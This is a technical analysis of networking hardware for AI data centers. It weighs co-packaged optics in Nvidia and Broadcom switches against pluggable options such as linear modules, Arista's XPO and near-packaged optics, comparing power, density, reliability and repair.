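| | SN6810-LD (Ethernet) | SN6800-LD (Ethernet) | Q3450-LD (InfiniBand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Active optical engines | 32 | 128 | 72 |
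| Lanes per engine, each way | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Total lanes, each way | 512 | 2,048 | 576 |
| Total bandwidth | 102.4 Tb/s | 409.6 Tb/s | 115.2 Tb/s |
| External lasers | 128 | 512 | 144 |
| How the engines attach | solder | solder | sockets |

Field results from Quantum-X therefore say more about Nvidia's micro-rings and external lasers than about the soldered engines in its Ethernet switches.

### The fiber shuffle and the size of the network

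Each front-panel port on the SN6800-LD has four lanes, and Patel and colleagues explain that fibers inside the switch connect each lane to a different one of the four switch chips. This arrangement, called the fiber shuffle, lets the box work as four separate 512-port switches, each carrying a share of every port's traffic.

A network with *L* layers of *k*-port switches can connect up to 2(*k*/2)^*L* endpoints, so going from 128 ports to 512 raises the limit of a two-layer network from 2 × 64² = 8,192 endpoints to 2 × 256² = 131,072. The formula includes the factor of two because the top-layer switches have nothing above them and can use all their ports to connect downward.

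Nvidia says the single-chip SN6810-LD can also run as 512 ports of 200 Gb/s, so an operator can build the larger network without the SN6800-LD. Four parallel two-layer networks of these switches, one for each lane, give every GPU its full 800 Gb/s. Each network needs 512 leaf switches and 256 spines, so the four need 3,072 SN6810-LDs. The same design takes 768 SN6800-LDs, which also contain 3,072 chips in total.

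The two designs have the same number of lanes but differ in their cabling. With single-chip switches, the four lanes from each GPU go to four different boxes, and each lane between a leaf and a spine also needs its own route. This requires about 1.05 million connections, with 524,288 below the leaf switches and as many above them. The operator also has to sort the lanes outside the boxes, using splitter cables, patch panels or separate shuffle boxes. With the SN6800-LD, four lanes can share a cable all the way from one box to the next, so 262,144 cables are enough. However, if a whole SN6800-LD fails, the GPUs connected to it lose all four lanes, whereas if a single-chip leaf switch fails, each affected GPU loses only a quarter of its bandwidth.

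If the operator used the chips as 128-port switches instead, reaching 131,072 GPUs would take a third layer of switches. Each GPU would account for five switch ports instead of three, and the network would need 5,120 chips instead of 3,072, or 1.67 times as many. That ratio probably explains Nvidia's claim that its multiplane designs need 1.7 times fewer switches. The saving comes from dividing the ports, not from co-packaged optics. The SN6600-LD, which takes pluggable transceivers, can also run as 512 ports of 200 Gb/s, so it could form a network of the same size with the same number of chips.

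## The case for moving optics into the switch now

Nvidia and Broadcom, which make co-packaged switches, and Lambda, which buys them from Nvidia, argue that data centers should start using the technology between racks now. Their case has four premises:

1. Larger networks have more layers of switches, so the number of transceivers grows faster than the number of GPUs.
2. Many AI sites have a fixed supply of power, so every watt the network uses is one the GPUs can't have.
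3. Each doubling of signaling speed makes it harder to get an electrical signal as far as the front panel.
4. A network with fewer active parts should fail less often.

If all four hold, the pluggable transceivers in the switches are the obvious parts to remove.

### Counting the transceivers

A data center with 128,000 GPUs needs roughly 655,000 pluggable transceivers in its switches, according to Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*. Lambda doesn't show its calculation, but the figure fits a three-layer network of 131,072 GPUs (128 × 1,024), in which each GPU accounts for five switch ports, or 655,360 in total. The network cards in the servers hold another 131,072 transceivers, for a total of six per GPU.

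| Layers of switches | Optical ports per GPU, on switches | Optical ports per GPU, on network card | Share on switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 83% |

With 128-port switches, a two-layer network can connect 8,192 GPUs using 24,576 switch ports. Growing to 131,072 GPUs requires a third layer, so 16 times as many GPUs need almost 27 times as many switch ports. When the number of layers stays the same, ports and GPUs grow at the same rate.

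The table assumes that even the link from the server to its leaf switch is optical. Nvidia explains that AI data centers now fill their racks with GPUs and move the leaf switches to the end of the row, which is too far from the servers for copper cables.

Lambda's total is high for a network built today. It counts one module for each 800 Gb/s port. Two-port modules would halve the number to 327,680. If the operator also splits the ports into 200 Gb/s lanes, two layers of switches are enough without co-packaged optics, and the switches need only 196,608 modules, 30% of Lambda's figure.

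### Which end of the link changes

A co-packaged switch replaces the transceiver only at its own end of a link. Links between two such switches have no pluggable modules, but a link from a server to a leaf switch still has one, in the server. Nvidia describes its GB300 racks connecting to Quantum-X switches this way, using a common pluggable format called OSFP. Lambda's statement that co-packaged optics "removes that component class entirely" is true of the switches but not of the whole network. In the three-layer example, 131,072 modules remain, along with their DSPs.

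Such mixed links work only if the co-packaged engine sends light in a form that the server's module can receive. Broadcom (2025) designed Davisson, its newest co-packaged switch device, to connect with linear pluggable optics, other co-packaged switches, and standard DR transceivers, which send each lane over its own fiber. An operator can therefore replace the switches without changing the servers.

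### Turning saved power into GPUs

Nvidia argues that in a data center with a fixed power supply, the power transceivers use can limit the size of the whole system. According to Lambda, the Quantum-X Q3450-LD, the co-packaged InfiniBand model, uses 3.95 kW, which is 3.05 kW less than the 7.0 kW of a standard switch. Lambda divides the total saving by the 1,400 W rating of a Blackwell Ultra GPU to work out how many more GPUs that power could run.

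| GPUs in the cluster | Co-packaged switches | Power saved | Equivalent in GPUs, by Lambda's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 12 | 37 kW | 26 |
| 10,368 | 216 | 658 kW | 470 |
| 41,472 | 1,440 | 4,392 kW | 3,137 |

The largest cluster needs a third layer of switches, so it saves about 106 W per GPU, compared with 63 W for the 10,368-GPU cluster.

Lambda acknowledges that cooling, rack layout and power distribution determine how many of the saved watts reach GPUs. Each GPU also needs power for its share of a server and a network. Patel and colleagues estimate 435 MW for 200,000 GPUs, or about 2,175 W each. At that rate, the saving in the 10,368-GPU cluster would power about 300 more GPUs instead of 470, an increase of about 3%. A company that rents out GPUs and can't get more electricity could sell that extra capacity, provided the saving per switch is as large as Lambda says.

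### Faster lanes and crowded front panels

Current switches run at 200 Gb/s per lane, and Broadcom is developing co-packaged optics for 400 Gb/s. With coding overhead, a 400 Gb/s lane runs at up to 448 Gb/s. A PAM4 signal would have to carry 224 billion symbols a second, which Patel and colleagues think is probably impractical over copper because of the loss and the power needed to overcome it. Using six or eight voltage levels would lower the symbol rate but leave even narrower gaps between levels. Patel and colleagues doubt that an electrical signal at this speed can travel more than a few centimeters, far short of the front panel.

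This argument is stronger for the next generation of switches than for the current one. Pluggable transceivers still work at 200 Gb/s per lane, and Nvidia sells them for the same Spectrum-6 chip. Co-packaged copper may offer another way to reach 400 Gb/s. It uses insulated cables that plug into the chip's package and bypass the circuit board, where much of the loss occurs. Broadcom is promoting it for links within racks, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

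Nvidia also argues that pluggable modules limit how many connections fit in a rack. ServerNews' *Micas Networks представила коммутаторы класса 102,4 Тбит/с на базе Broadcom Tomahawk 6* (2026) describes three Micas Networks switches based on Broadcom's 102.4 Tb/s Tomahawk 6 family. The air-cooled model with pluggable optics is 4U high, the liquid-cooled pluggable model is 2U and the liquid-cooled co-packaged model is 1U. Liquid cooling therefore halves the height, and co-packaging halves it again. Nvidia's co-packaged SN6810-LD, however, is 2U, the same height as its pluggable SN6600-LD.

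### Why fewer parts should mean fewer failures

A network with hundreds of thousands of transceivers will have frequent failures even if each transceiver is reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that each one runs for an average of a million hours between failures. Lambda's example network, which has 786,432 transceivers including those in the servers, would have a failure about every 76 minutes. Removing the switch modules would leave the 131,072 transceivers in the servers, with a failure about every 7.6 hours.

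That sixfold improvement is the upper limit in this example, because it assumes that the optical engines and lasers replacing the modules never fail. If the pluggable switches used two-port modules, the limit would be 3.5 times. Nvidia's claim of a tenfold gain therefore probably refers only to the optics in the switches, unless the server modules fail much less often than the others.

The companies also expect the remaining parts to be more dependable. Broadcom says building the engines into the switch package avoids many of the manufacturing and test variations that affect separate modules. Nvidia says technicians have fewer chances to damage equipment during repairs. Neither claim follows from the parts count, so both need evidence from running switches. Early tests on Broadcom's hardware are encouraging.

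Lambda considers failures more disruptive for AI agents than for training. A training job can save its progress and resume, but an agent partway through a long task often can't. This makes reliability more valuable to Lambda's customers, although software that lets agents save their progress would also make failures less disruptive.

### Broadcom's three generations

Broadcom reached the same conclusion before Nvidia. Its first co-packaged device, Humboldt, dates from 2021, according to RTTNews. Half of Humboldt's bandwidth went through four optical engines and the other half through ordinary electrical connections to 32 ports of 400 Gb/s. In August 2022, Broadcom (2022) announced a partnership with the Chinese internet company Tencent to bring Humboldt into cloud data centers. Gazettabyte's *Tencent makes its co-packaged optics move* identifies Tencent as the first operator of very large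 data centers to announce such a deployment.

The early case for co-packaged optics was about cost as well as power. Electronic Design's *Broadcom's First Switch with Co-Packaged Optics is Cloud-Bound* reports Broadcom's claim that customers spent about ten times as much on optics as on switch chips. Broadcom promised a lower cost per bit and said that 800 Gb/s of bandwidth took 7 W in Humboldt, its co-packaged switch, compared with about 16 W in a pluggable module. Co-packaging also lets a chip company collect some of the money that would otherwise go to transceiver makers.

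The second generation, Bailly, made all the switch's bandwidth optical. Broadcom confirmed commercial deliveries in March 2024, and Micas later put an air-cooled 4U switch based on Bailly into volume production, as Converge Digest reports. Davisson followed in October 2025 with twice the bandwidth.

| | Humboldt | Bailly | Davisson | Nvidia SN6810-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch chip | Tomahawk 4 | Tomahawk 5 | Tomahawk 6 | Spectrum-6 |
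| Total bandwidth | 25.6 Tb/s | 51.2 Tb/s | 102.4 Tb/s | 102.4 Tb/s |
| Share that is optical | half | all | all | all |
| Optical engines | 4 × 3.2 Tb/s | 8 × 6.4 Tb/s | 16 × 6.4 Tb/s | 32 × 3.2 Tb/s |
| Speed per lane | 100 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s |

Bailly differs from Nvidia's design in its Mach-Zehnder modulators and its use of the FR4 standard, which combines four wavelengths in one fiber, so a 400 Gb/s port needs only one pair of fibers. Davisson is closer to Nvidia's design, with engines made using TSMC's COUPE process, 200 Gb/s lanes, replaceable external laser modules and one lane per fiber. But each Davisson engine carries twice the bandwidth of one of Nvidia's, so the failure of a whole engine would affect eight 800 Gb/s ports instead of four.

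Nvidia sells finished switches, while Broadcom supplies its chip and optics to other switch makers. Two of these, Celestica and Micas, presented Davisson models in October 2026. According to ServerNews' *64 порта на 1,6 Тбит/с и СЖО* (2026), Celestica's DS6005 has 64 ports of 1.6 Tb/s, liquid cooling and 16 laser modules that technicians can replace while the switch is running. Both companies use SONiC, an open-source network operating system.

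Broadcom announced in October 2025 that it was "now shipping" Davisson, but in the same announcement it described these shipments as samples for early customers. Micas plans to start making its Davisson switch in the first quarter of 2027. Broadcom was first to sell co-packaged switches, but Nvidia appears to be ahead in producing them at 102.4 Tb/s.

Broadcom can support co-packaged optics without expecting pluggable transceivers to disappear, because it also makes the DSPs inside them and can profit whichever format its customers choose. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, described the company in June 2026 as the "de facto standard" in both co-packaged optics and DSPs for 1.6 Tb/s modules. In September, CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reported that Broadcom was expanding its production of lasers for optical links.

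### Learning before the larger market arrives

None of the four premises explains why a data center should adopt the first generation of these switches instead of waiting for the second or third. Lambda says adopting early lets it solve practical problems before they affect customers. Lambda and Nvidia staff used engineering samples of the Q3450-LD to check how the switch fits the rack, lines up with the busbar and connects to the cooling system, and to work out how to route the fibers. Lambda found that the switch needs more advance planning than one with pluggable optics. Nvidia claims that co-packaged optics make deployment 1.3 times faster, but any gain probably comes after that planning.

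Lambda plans to apply what it learns more widely, using both Quantum-X and Spectrum-X photonics switches in its GB300 and Vera Rubin clusters, according to its *Silicon Photonics for AI Clusters*.

Manufacturers stand to gain more from co-packaged optics in the scale-up network, where copper's short reach limits how many GPUs can work closely together. Patel and colleagues expect this market to become much bigger than the market for links between racks. They describe Nvidia's current switches as a "practice run" that lets suppliers build up production and gives Nvidia data on reliability and repairs. It is also safer to learn from faults in scale-out switches than from faults in the links that GPUs use to share memory.

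Broadcom's experience gives this argument some support. When it introduced its 200 Gb/s technology in May 2025, Broadcom (2025) reported that work on the previous generation had improved assembly, cooling, fiber routing and the share of usable parts. Much of that knowledge should carry over to links between GPUs, even if the engines there use a different optical design. But manufacturers and later buyers get most of the benefit, while the first customers bear more of the risk. An early buyer therefore needs a gain of its own, such as Lambda's extra power for GPUs, to justify the purchase.

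## The case for keeping optics pluggable

Andy Bechtolsheim, co-founder of the switch maker Arista, argues that data centers can get most of the power saving of co-packaged optics and still use modules that a technician can pull out of the front panel. He favors modules with some or all of the DSP removed to save power. Arista and its partners have also designed a larger, liquid-cooled module called XPO (extra-dense pluggable optics) to save space.

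The approach builds on a large industry. In autumn 2025, Bechtolsheim said that 99.9% of the optics then shipping were pluggable, according to Converge Digest's *Arista's Andy Bechtolsheim*. Arista's *AI Datacenters are Reshaping the Optics Industry* projects more than 100 million modules in 2026 for OSFP, the most common format in AI networks.

### Taking the DSP out of the module

When two switches communicate through fully retimed modules, four circuits clean up the signal: the SerDes in each switch chip and the DSP in each module. With linear pluggable optics (LPO), only the two SerDes remain (Alavirad, 2026, *Architectural Trends in Optical Interconnects for the AI Scale-Up Fabric*). The amplifiers in a linear module are simple analog circuits that pass on most of the distortion they receive.

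Each DSP in a retimed link removes distortion before passing the signal on, but in a linear link the distortion from both stretches of copper and from the optics accumulates. The sending SerDes has to shape the signal in advance to counteract some of it, and the receiving SerDes has to remove the rest.

Transmit-retimed modules, also called half-retimed or linear-receive optics, keep the DSP for outgoing signals only. Early tests suggest that the DSP is more useful there than on incoming signals. Converge Digest reports that linear modules at 200 Gb/s per lane received well even in poor conditions, but that their transmit side was sensitive to reflections and to interference between neighboring lanes at the connector.

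The chipmaker Semtech, which promotes linear modules, has published power targets for each type. *Semtech sets 200G LPO targets for data centre links* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the wattages below. The other figures assume eight-lane, 1.6 Tb/s modules. A 102.4 Tb/s switch needs 64 of them.

| Module | Where it has a DSP | Power per module | Energy per bit | Power for 64 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
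| Fully retimed | both directions | 23–25 W | 14–16 pJ | 1.5–1.6 kW |
| Transmit-retimed | sending only | about 16 W | 10 pJ | 1.0 kW |
| Linear | neither direction | about 10 W | 6 pJ | 0.6 kW |

These figures fit Bechtolsheim's estimate that the two simpler types cut optical power by 30 to 65%. By these numbers, linear modules would save 830 to 960 W per switch, but Semtech itself claims only about 500 W, or nearly 1 kW with cooling. Semtech also expects the next fully retimed modules to use about 20 W, which would narrow the gap.

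Co-packaged optics may not use much less power than linear modules. Patel and colleagues estimate that the engines and lasers in Nvidia's Quantum-X Q3450, its InfiniBand model, use 4 to 5 W per 800 Gb/s, or 8 to 10 W per 1.6 Tb/s, which is about the same as Semtech's target. They also modeled a cluster of Nvidia GB300 racks with three layers of switches. Linear modules in the scale-out network reduced total network power by 16%, and co-packaged switches reduced it by 23%. By this estimate, an operator could get about 70% of the saving by changing only the modules.

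Adtran, a maker of networking equipment, has designed an 800 Gb/s linear pluggable module that needs about 1 pJ per bit, compared with about 5 for co-packaged optics, according to Gazettabyte's *Adtran breaks the 1W barrier with 800G linear pluggable optics*. The module uses a different kind of laser, the single-mode VCSEL, and Adtran plans to start production in early 2027. The 1 pJ figure leaves out the SerDes in the switch chip, which does more signal processing when the module has no DSP.

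### What linear modules require of the switch

Linear modules have been available for several years, but Patel and colleagues write that they have not been widely adopted. One reason is that they tolerate much less electrical loss. Mitchell gives a limit of 22 dB between the switch chip and the chip in a linear module, compared with up to 32 dB for a fully retimed one. At those limits, the signal reaching a linear module must keep ten times as much of its power as the signal reaching a retimed one.

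Nvidia also gives 22 dB as the highest loss in a switch with pluggable optics. If it measures the loss the same way, the ports with the longest copper paths would have no margin. Semtech hopes to raise the limit to 26 dB once it can confirm this works. The optical part of the link also has a tight budget without a DSP. Semtech's target is 500 m of fiber with 3 dB of optical loss, though a link with a strong transmitter and a sensitive receiver could reach about 2 km.

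The switch also needs calibration, because the copper to each port differs in length and shape. Engineers plug a test board into the switch in place of a module, adjust how the SerDes shapes the signal, and check that it arrives with the strength and form the module needs. Once they have done this for a combination of switch and module, software can load the right settings whenever someone inserts that module. According to DataCenterNews, Semtech says operators don't necessarily need new switch chips, since the SerDes in existing ones may be good enough.

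Alavirad, an engineer at Dell, expects linear modules to spread from the network cards in servers, where the copper path is short and the same on every card. If the switch keeps its fully retimed modules, all its ports behave alike for the card, and the link has three signal-cleaning circuits instead of four. Power and cooling are also scarcer in a server than in a switch, so saving a watt there matters more. His examples pair network cards with Broadcom's older Tomahawk 4 and 5 switch chips, so they are weak evidence for lanes at 200 Gb/s.

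Starting with the network card would also complement co-packaged switches. An operator using Broadcom's Davisson switch, for example, could pair its co-packaged optics with a linear module at the server end of the link, with no DSP in the optics at either end.

Linear modules are harder to use throughout a network with equipment from many suppliers. Dell's answer is for one company to sell the switch, modules and server as a tested set, but buyers then lose some of the freedom that makes pluggable optics attractive. Alibaba Cloud recommends fully retimed or transmit-retimed modules between racks because they work with a wider range of equipment, according to besthub.dev's *Why NPO Beats CPO for AI Data Center Scale‑up*. If other operators agree, the realistic power saving between racks is closer to that of the 16 W module than that of the 10 W one.

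### XPO: one module in place of eight

Arista announced XPO on 12 March 2026, along with a multi-source agreement, in which companies commit to a common design so that buyers can mix their products. The agreement began with 45 members besides Arista. It had more than 150 by November, according to *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (Optics & Photonics News, 2026), which Bechtolsheim co-wrote.

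Each XPO module has 64 lanes at 200 Gb/s, or 12.8 Tb/s in total, as much as eight 1.6 Tb/s OSFP modules. Arista's white paper *XPO* lists the module as 60.8 mm wide, 111.8 mm long and 21.3 mm high. It contains two circuit boards with 32 lanes each, separated by a metal plate with liquid flowing through it. The hottest parts, such as the laser drivers, face the plate, and the cooler ones face outward.

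The plate can remove more than 400 W of heat using water at 40 to 45°C. Arista says this keeps the parts 20 to 25°C cooler than in an air-cooled module, which should make them last longer. The coolant flows through connectors that seal themselves when a technician removes the module, and Arista rates them for 500 insertions. The module's many electrical contacts make it hard to insert, so it has a lever that multiplies the technician's force by 11.

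XPO also takes power at a higher voltage. An OSFP module runs on 3.3 V, at which a 400 W module would draw about 120 A. XPO takes about 50 V directly from the rack's busbar, which reduces the current to 8 A and allows a much smaller connector. Each 32-lane board has one controller and one set of voltage converters, whereas four OSFP modules would have four of each.

The main benefit of XPO modules is density. Bechtolsheim and his co-authors calculate that 32 OSFP modules fit in one rack unit, for a total of 32 × 1.6 = 51.2 Tb/s. A 102.4 Tb/s switch therefore needs two rack units, and a 204.8 Tb/s switch needs four. Sixteen XPO modules provide 16 × 12.8 = 204.8 Tb/s in a single rack unit. The module's dimensions imply two rows of eight, about 49 cm wide and 43 mm high.

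This weakens the argument that only co-packaged optics can fit enough connections into a rack. The table compares XPO with the co-packaged switches described earlier.

| Hardware | Optics | Bandwidth per rack unit |
|---|---|---|
| OSFP modules | pluggable | 51.2 Tb/s |
| Nvidia SN6810-LD | co-packaged | 51.2 Tb/s |
| Nvidia SN6800-LD | co-packaged | 82 Tb/s |
| Micas switch with Broadcom's Davisson | co-packaged | 102.4 Tb/s |
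| XPO modules | pluggable | 204.8 Tb/s |

The XPO and OSFP rows show what the front panel can hold, while the other rows describe whole switches. The XPO rack unit is also slightly taller, because Arista uses the Open Rack standard. Filling one rack unit with XPO modules would require two of today's 102.4 Tb/s chips, or one next-generation chip, behind the panel.

Arista estimates that a 400 MW data center with about 128,000 GPUs in 1,024 racks would need 1,408 switch racks with OSFP and 352 with XPO. But 768 of the 1,056 racks saved belong to the scale-up network, which today mostly uses copper inside the GPU racks. The scale-out network would go from 384 switch racks to 96. That reduces the combined number of GPU and scale-out switch racks by about 20%, roughly half of the 44% saving in floor space that Arista advertises.

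### Power figures and shipping dates

Density by itself does not save power. In Arista's comparison, a rack of XPO switches carries four times as much data as a rack of OSFP switches but also uses four times as much power, 128 kW instead of 32 kW. Any saving per bit must come from inside the module. Arista says that XPO's cleaner electrical path makes it easier to leave out the DSP, and that supplying 50 V directly wastes less power in conversion.

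The 400 W in the white paper is a cooling limit. It allows for high-power modules that send data between cities, but most modules would use much less. Arista's 128 kW rack holds 32 switches with 16 modules each, so even if the modules used all of the rack's power, each would draw only 250 W. Multiplying Semtech's targets by eight suggests about 80 W for a linear XPO module, 130 W for a transmit-retimed one and 190 W for a fully retimed one.

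Operators can't yet buy XPO in volume. When Arista announced the format, *Why Arista's New Optical Transceiver Is a Big Deal* (Jander, 2026) reported that production was unlikely before 2027. The Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES reports that several suppliers expect mass production in 2027 and that Microsoft has publicly supported the format. According to a sponsored article in Data Center Frontier, *“x”PO Technologies Accelerate Evolution, Reshaping the Optical Interconnect Landscape*, the module maker Eoptolink showed a 12.8 Tb/s module in March 2026, and its competitor InnoLight was developing one for sampling and testing.

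Bechtolsheim has called the error rates of early linear and retimed prototypes promising, but evidence from working data centers will take longer. In December 2026, a buyer who wants pluggable optics has to use OSFP modules, while Nvidia's liquid-cooled co-packaged switches are already in production. XPO is therefore a reason to delay buying those switches, but buyers can't yet choose it instead.

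### Choosing the optics late, and replacing them by hand

Pluggable optics let an operator buy a switch first and decide later what each port will connect to. A link between neighboring rows can use an inexpensive module, and a link to another building can use one with a longer reach. Operators can also leave sockets empty until they need them. Bechtolsheim and his co-authors call this "late-binding flexibility".

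With co-packaged optics, the switch manufacturer chooses the optics. Broadcom's Bailly and Davisson switches, for example, send light in incompatible forms, so an operator with Bailly switches has to use matching optics at the other end of every link. An operator with pluggable switches could move from one form to the other by changing the modules.

Pluggable modules also let optical technology develop on its own schedule. In Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum*, Bechtolsheim says of pluggable optics that "you can plug in whatever technology works best when the system is ready". Operators can add a better laser or modulator to an existing switch by installing a new module, whereas a co-packaged switch keeps its original optics, apart from its external lasers.

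Pluggable optics are also simpler to repair, because a technician can replace a failed module while the rest of the switch keeps running. With co-packaged optics, a failed laser module is just as easy to replace, but Patel and colleagues warn that a failed optical engine could make the whole switch unusable. Buyers of pluggable optics can also choose among many module makers, whose competition helps keep prices down. About 20 of these makers had joined the XPO agreement by March.

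XPO gives up some of these advantages. Pulling out one module disconnects sixteen 800 Gb/s ports, compared with two for an OSFP module, and each replacement involves a coolant connection, which air-cooled modules don't have. An optical engine in Nvidia's Ethernet switches serves only four ports, so an optics failure could initially take more ports out of service with XPO, but a technician can restore them without removing the switch.

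### The copper that remains

With a linear module, the signal still has to cross the copper to the front panel. By Kohli and Teissier's figures, a SerDes can use 3.5 pJ per bit more on a high-loss path than on a low-loss one, or 5.6 W more for every 1.6 Tb/s. So even if a linear module used as little power as a co-packaged engine, the whole switch could still use noticeably more than a co-packaged one.

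Co-packaged switches get this saving only if their SerDes takes advantage of the shorter path. Nvidia uses the same Spectrum-6 chip with both pluggable and co-packaged optics, so its SerDes probably contains the circuits for a long path. If so, the saving depends on how many of those circuits Nvidia can turn down or switch off.

The problem gets worse at 400 Gb/s per lane. The metal contacts along the edge of today's modules are close to their limit at that speed, according to DIGITIMES's *可插拔光模組外型走向分歧 機櫃設計權是主要變數* (2026). Bechtolsheim agrees that current connectors are not good enough and that 400 Gb/s lanes will need new module formats.

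Arista's main answer is to keep the signal off the circuit board. In its XPO design, co-packaged copper cables carry it from the chip's package to the module connector. The XPO group also plans a 25.6 Tb/s module that would keep the 64 lanes and run each at 400 Gb/s. ServerNews' *Пропускная способность оптических модулей XPO вырастет вдвое* (2026) describes this as double the present bandwidth.

Bechtolsheim has also presented simulations in which 1.2 m copper cables, several times longer than the distance to the front panel, worked at up to 425 Gb/s per lane. But the simulated cables lost 40 to 41 dB, far above the 22 dB limit for today's linear modules. The result suggests that copper can still connect two chips that have powerful SerDes circuits. It doesn't show that a module without a DSP would work at that speed, and a module that needed one would bring back much of the DSP's power consumption.

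Even Nvidia, the leading seller of co-packaged switches, evidently expects customers to keep buying pluggable optics for at least one more generation. On 12 October 2026, Nvidia and Cisco (2026) announced a new format, the Ultra-Dense Small Form Factor Pluggable (USFP), with 400 Gb/s electrical lanes and a capacity of up to 12.8 Tb/s. According to Telecompaper's *Cisco, Nvidia debut ultra-dense pluggable optics with 400 Gbps electrical lanes*, the first modules will have 16 lanes in about the same space as an OSFP module, which gives them a capacity of 6.4 Tb/s.

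The two companies claim that USFP is 1.3 times as power-efficient as today's 200 Gb/s optics, which means about 23% less energy per bit. Nvidia claims a factor of five for co-packaged optics, so USFP extends the life of pluggable modules but doesn't match the efficiency Nvidia advertises. DIGITIMES reports that USFP and XPO are incompatible, so USFP also divides the pluggable market. Operators who want a free choice of module makers may first have to pick one of the two formats.

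### Near-packaged optics as a middle course

Near-packaged optics (NPO) shorten the copper path but keep the optical engine out of the chip's package, usually in a socket, so a technician can replace it separately. TrendForce describes NPO as a transitional technology that many cloud companies favor because it saves power and still lets them repair the optics and buy from several suppliers.

The best-known supporters of near-packaged optics (NPO) are the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba Cloud considers NPO the realistic choice for 2026 to 2028. It accepts that co-packaged optics have excellent signal quality, but objects that they tie the design of the chip too closely to that of the optics, depend on a closed group of suppliers and are far from mass production. Nvidia's August announcement of full production has weakened the last objection, but not the other two.

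Alibaba's argument is mainly about scale-up networks. Between racks, it prefers pluggable modules with at least some retiming, so its support for NPO does not extend to replacing the pluggable modules in the switches that compete with Spectrum-X.

NPO is also less convenient than front-panel optics. Eoptolink's near-packaged module carries 6.4 Tb/s over 32 lanes (Eoptolink, 2026). A 102.4 Tb/s switch would need 16 of them, all inside the box, so replacing one would normally mean opening the switch and interrupting far more than the eight 800 Gb/s ports it serves. Bechtolsheim and his co-authors add that NPO, like co-packaged optics, tends to require choosing the type of optics early.

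Eoptolink and InnoLight are developing both XPO and near-packaged modules, which suggests that the suppliers don't yet know which format will win. Marvell, which makes DSPs for optical modules, has also joined the XPO agreement and expects the format to complement other kinds of optics. XPO can use fully retimed, transmit-retimed or linear designs, so Marvell could keep selling DSPs even if the format succeeds.

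## The case for waiting, or for starting with links between GPUs

Some analysts and engineers accept that co-packaged optics work but doubt that data centers should start with the links between racks. In January 2026, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected few operators to buy the first co-packaged scale-out switches. Between racks, the technology replaces pluggable modules that already work, and it saves only a few percent of a cluster's power. Operators also have to accept harder repairs, an unfamiliar kind of failure and less power to bargain over price. Patel and colleagues think the technology would be much more useful in the scale-up network, where copper limits how many GPUs can work closely together.

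### From "can we" to "should we"

Drew Alduino of Meta said at the Optica Executive Forum in March 2026 that engineers had largely worked out how to build these systems, and that the real question now was whether they should. Converge Digest reports that Alduino's main criteria are reliability, availability and serviceability. If one failure disables a large part of a cluster and takes a long time to repair, the operator has to buy spare capacity. A 2% saving in power would be worth little if the operator had to keep an extra 2% of its GPUs in reserve.

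Alduino was not arguing against the technology. Meta is designing its Hyperion site in Louisiana to exceed 5 GW, and 2% of 5 GW is 100 MW. Meta's early tests also suggest that co-packaged optics fail less often than pluggable modules, and the company is looking at designs that technicians could repair on site.

Yi and Wilkerson argue in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (2026) that co-packaging commits the buyer to a whole system. It ties repairs and upgrades to the switch chip, and the company that assembles the package has to pay for faulty optics.

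That cost can rise quickly, because the yield of an assembly is the product of the yields of its parts. If each of 32 optical engines had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, all 32 would work in only 72% of packages. Yi and Wilkerson also warn that the energy needed to stabilize temperatures and tune wavelengths can offset some of the energy saved by shorter copper connections.

Yi and Wilkerson do not measure how large these effects are, and Nvidia's design reduces some of them. Its lasers are replaceable, and the four spare engines that Patel and colleagues report should save some packages with a faulty engine. The argument also applies more strongly to GPUs than to switches, because an optical engine inside a GPU's package would sit beside a hotter and more expensive chip. Yi and Wilkerson's reasons for caution about co-packaged optics between racks are therefore not reasons to start with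 GPUs instead.

### Why links between GPUs may gain more

Each GPU in Nvidia's Blackwell generation has 7.2 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth, nine times its scale-out bandwidth. Kohli and Teissier estimate that scale-up links account for more than 80% of a data center's bandwidth during training.

Copper carries this traffic today, but only over short distances. Patel and colleagues put its limit at two meters when each lane runs at 200 Gb/s. Kohli and Teissier give just under one meter for passive cables, which have no electronics to restore the signal. Active cables can reach three meters, but retiming the signal takes another 1.1 pJ per bit. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has more than 5,000 passive copper cables totaling 3.2 km, so they average about 60 cm each.

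This short reach limits a scale-up group to one or two racks. Operators want larger groups because the GPUs in a group can exchange data quickly enough to run one large model together. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia's move from 8 GPUs in a group to 72 greatly increased how much work its systems could do. Alduino thinks that copper approaches its practical limits in groups of more than 144 chips, and that groups of more than 256 chips will probably need optics. Huawei and Google each plan groups of more than 9,000 chips.

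Pluggable optics could cover the distance, but each Blackwell GPU would need nine 800 Gb/s modules. At 16 W each, they would draw 144 W per GPU, or about 10 kW for a rack of 72, not counting the modules at the switch end. Co-packaged optics would draw 36 to 45 W per GPU if they matched the efficiency that Patel and colleagues estimate for Nvidia's Quantum-X switch.

Space at the edge of the chip is another constraint. Over five generations, NVLink's bandwidth grew about elevenfold, almost entirely because lanes became ten times faster, while the number of lanes rose only from 32 to 36. For Rubin, Nvidia doubled the bandwidth again by sending data in both directions over the same wires, but Patel and colleagues expect further doublings to be difficult.

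With an optical engine a few millimeters away, a GPU could use many slower parallel connections instead of a few fast ones. Patel and colleagues estimate that such an interface could carry about 10 Tb/s per millimeter of chip edge, compared with 0.4 Tb/s for today's SerDes. To reach that density, the engine and the GPU would have to share an interposer, a layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Such a design is still a long way from production.

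Optics would not save power on the short links that copper already handles. Kohli and Teissier, who favor a different kind of laser from Nvidia's, put a passive copper link at 5 pJ per bit and current co-packaged optics from Nvidia and Broadcom at about 8, including the SerDes. At 7.2 Tb/s, replacing copper with optics would add about 22 W per GPU. The benefit has to come from connecting more GPUs, but distance adds delay. Light takes about 150 nanoseconds to cross 30 m of fiber, which is comparable to the entire delay of a typical scale-up link today.

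### Nvidia's plans for optical NVLink

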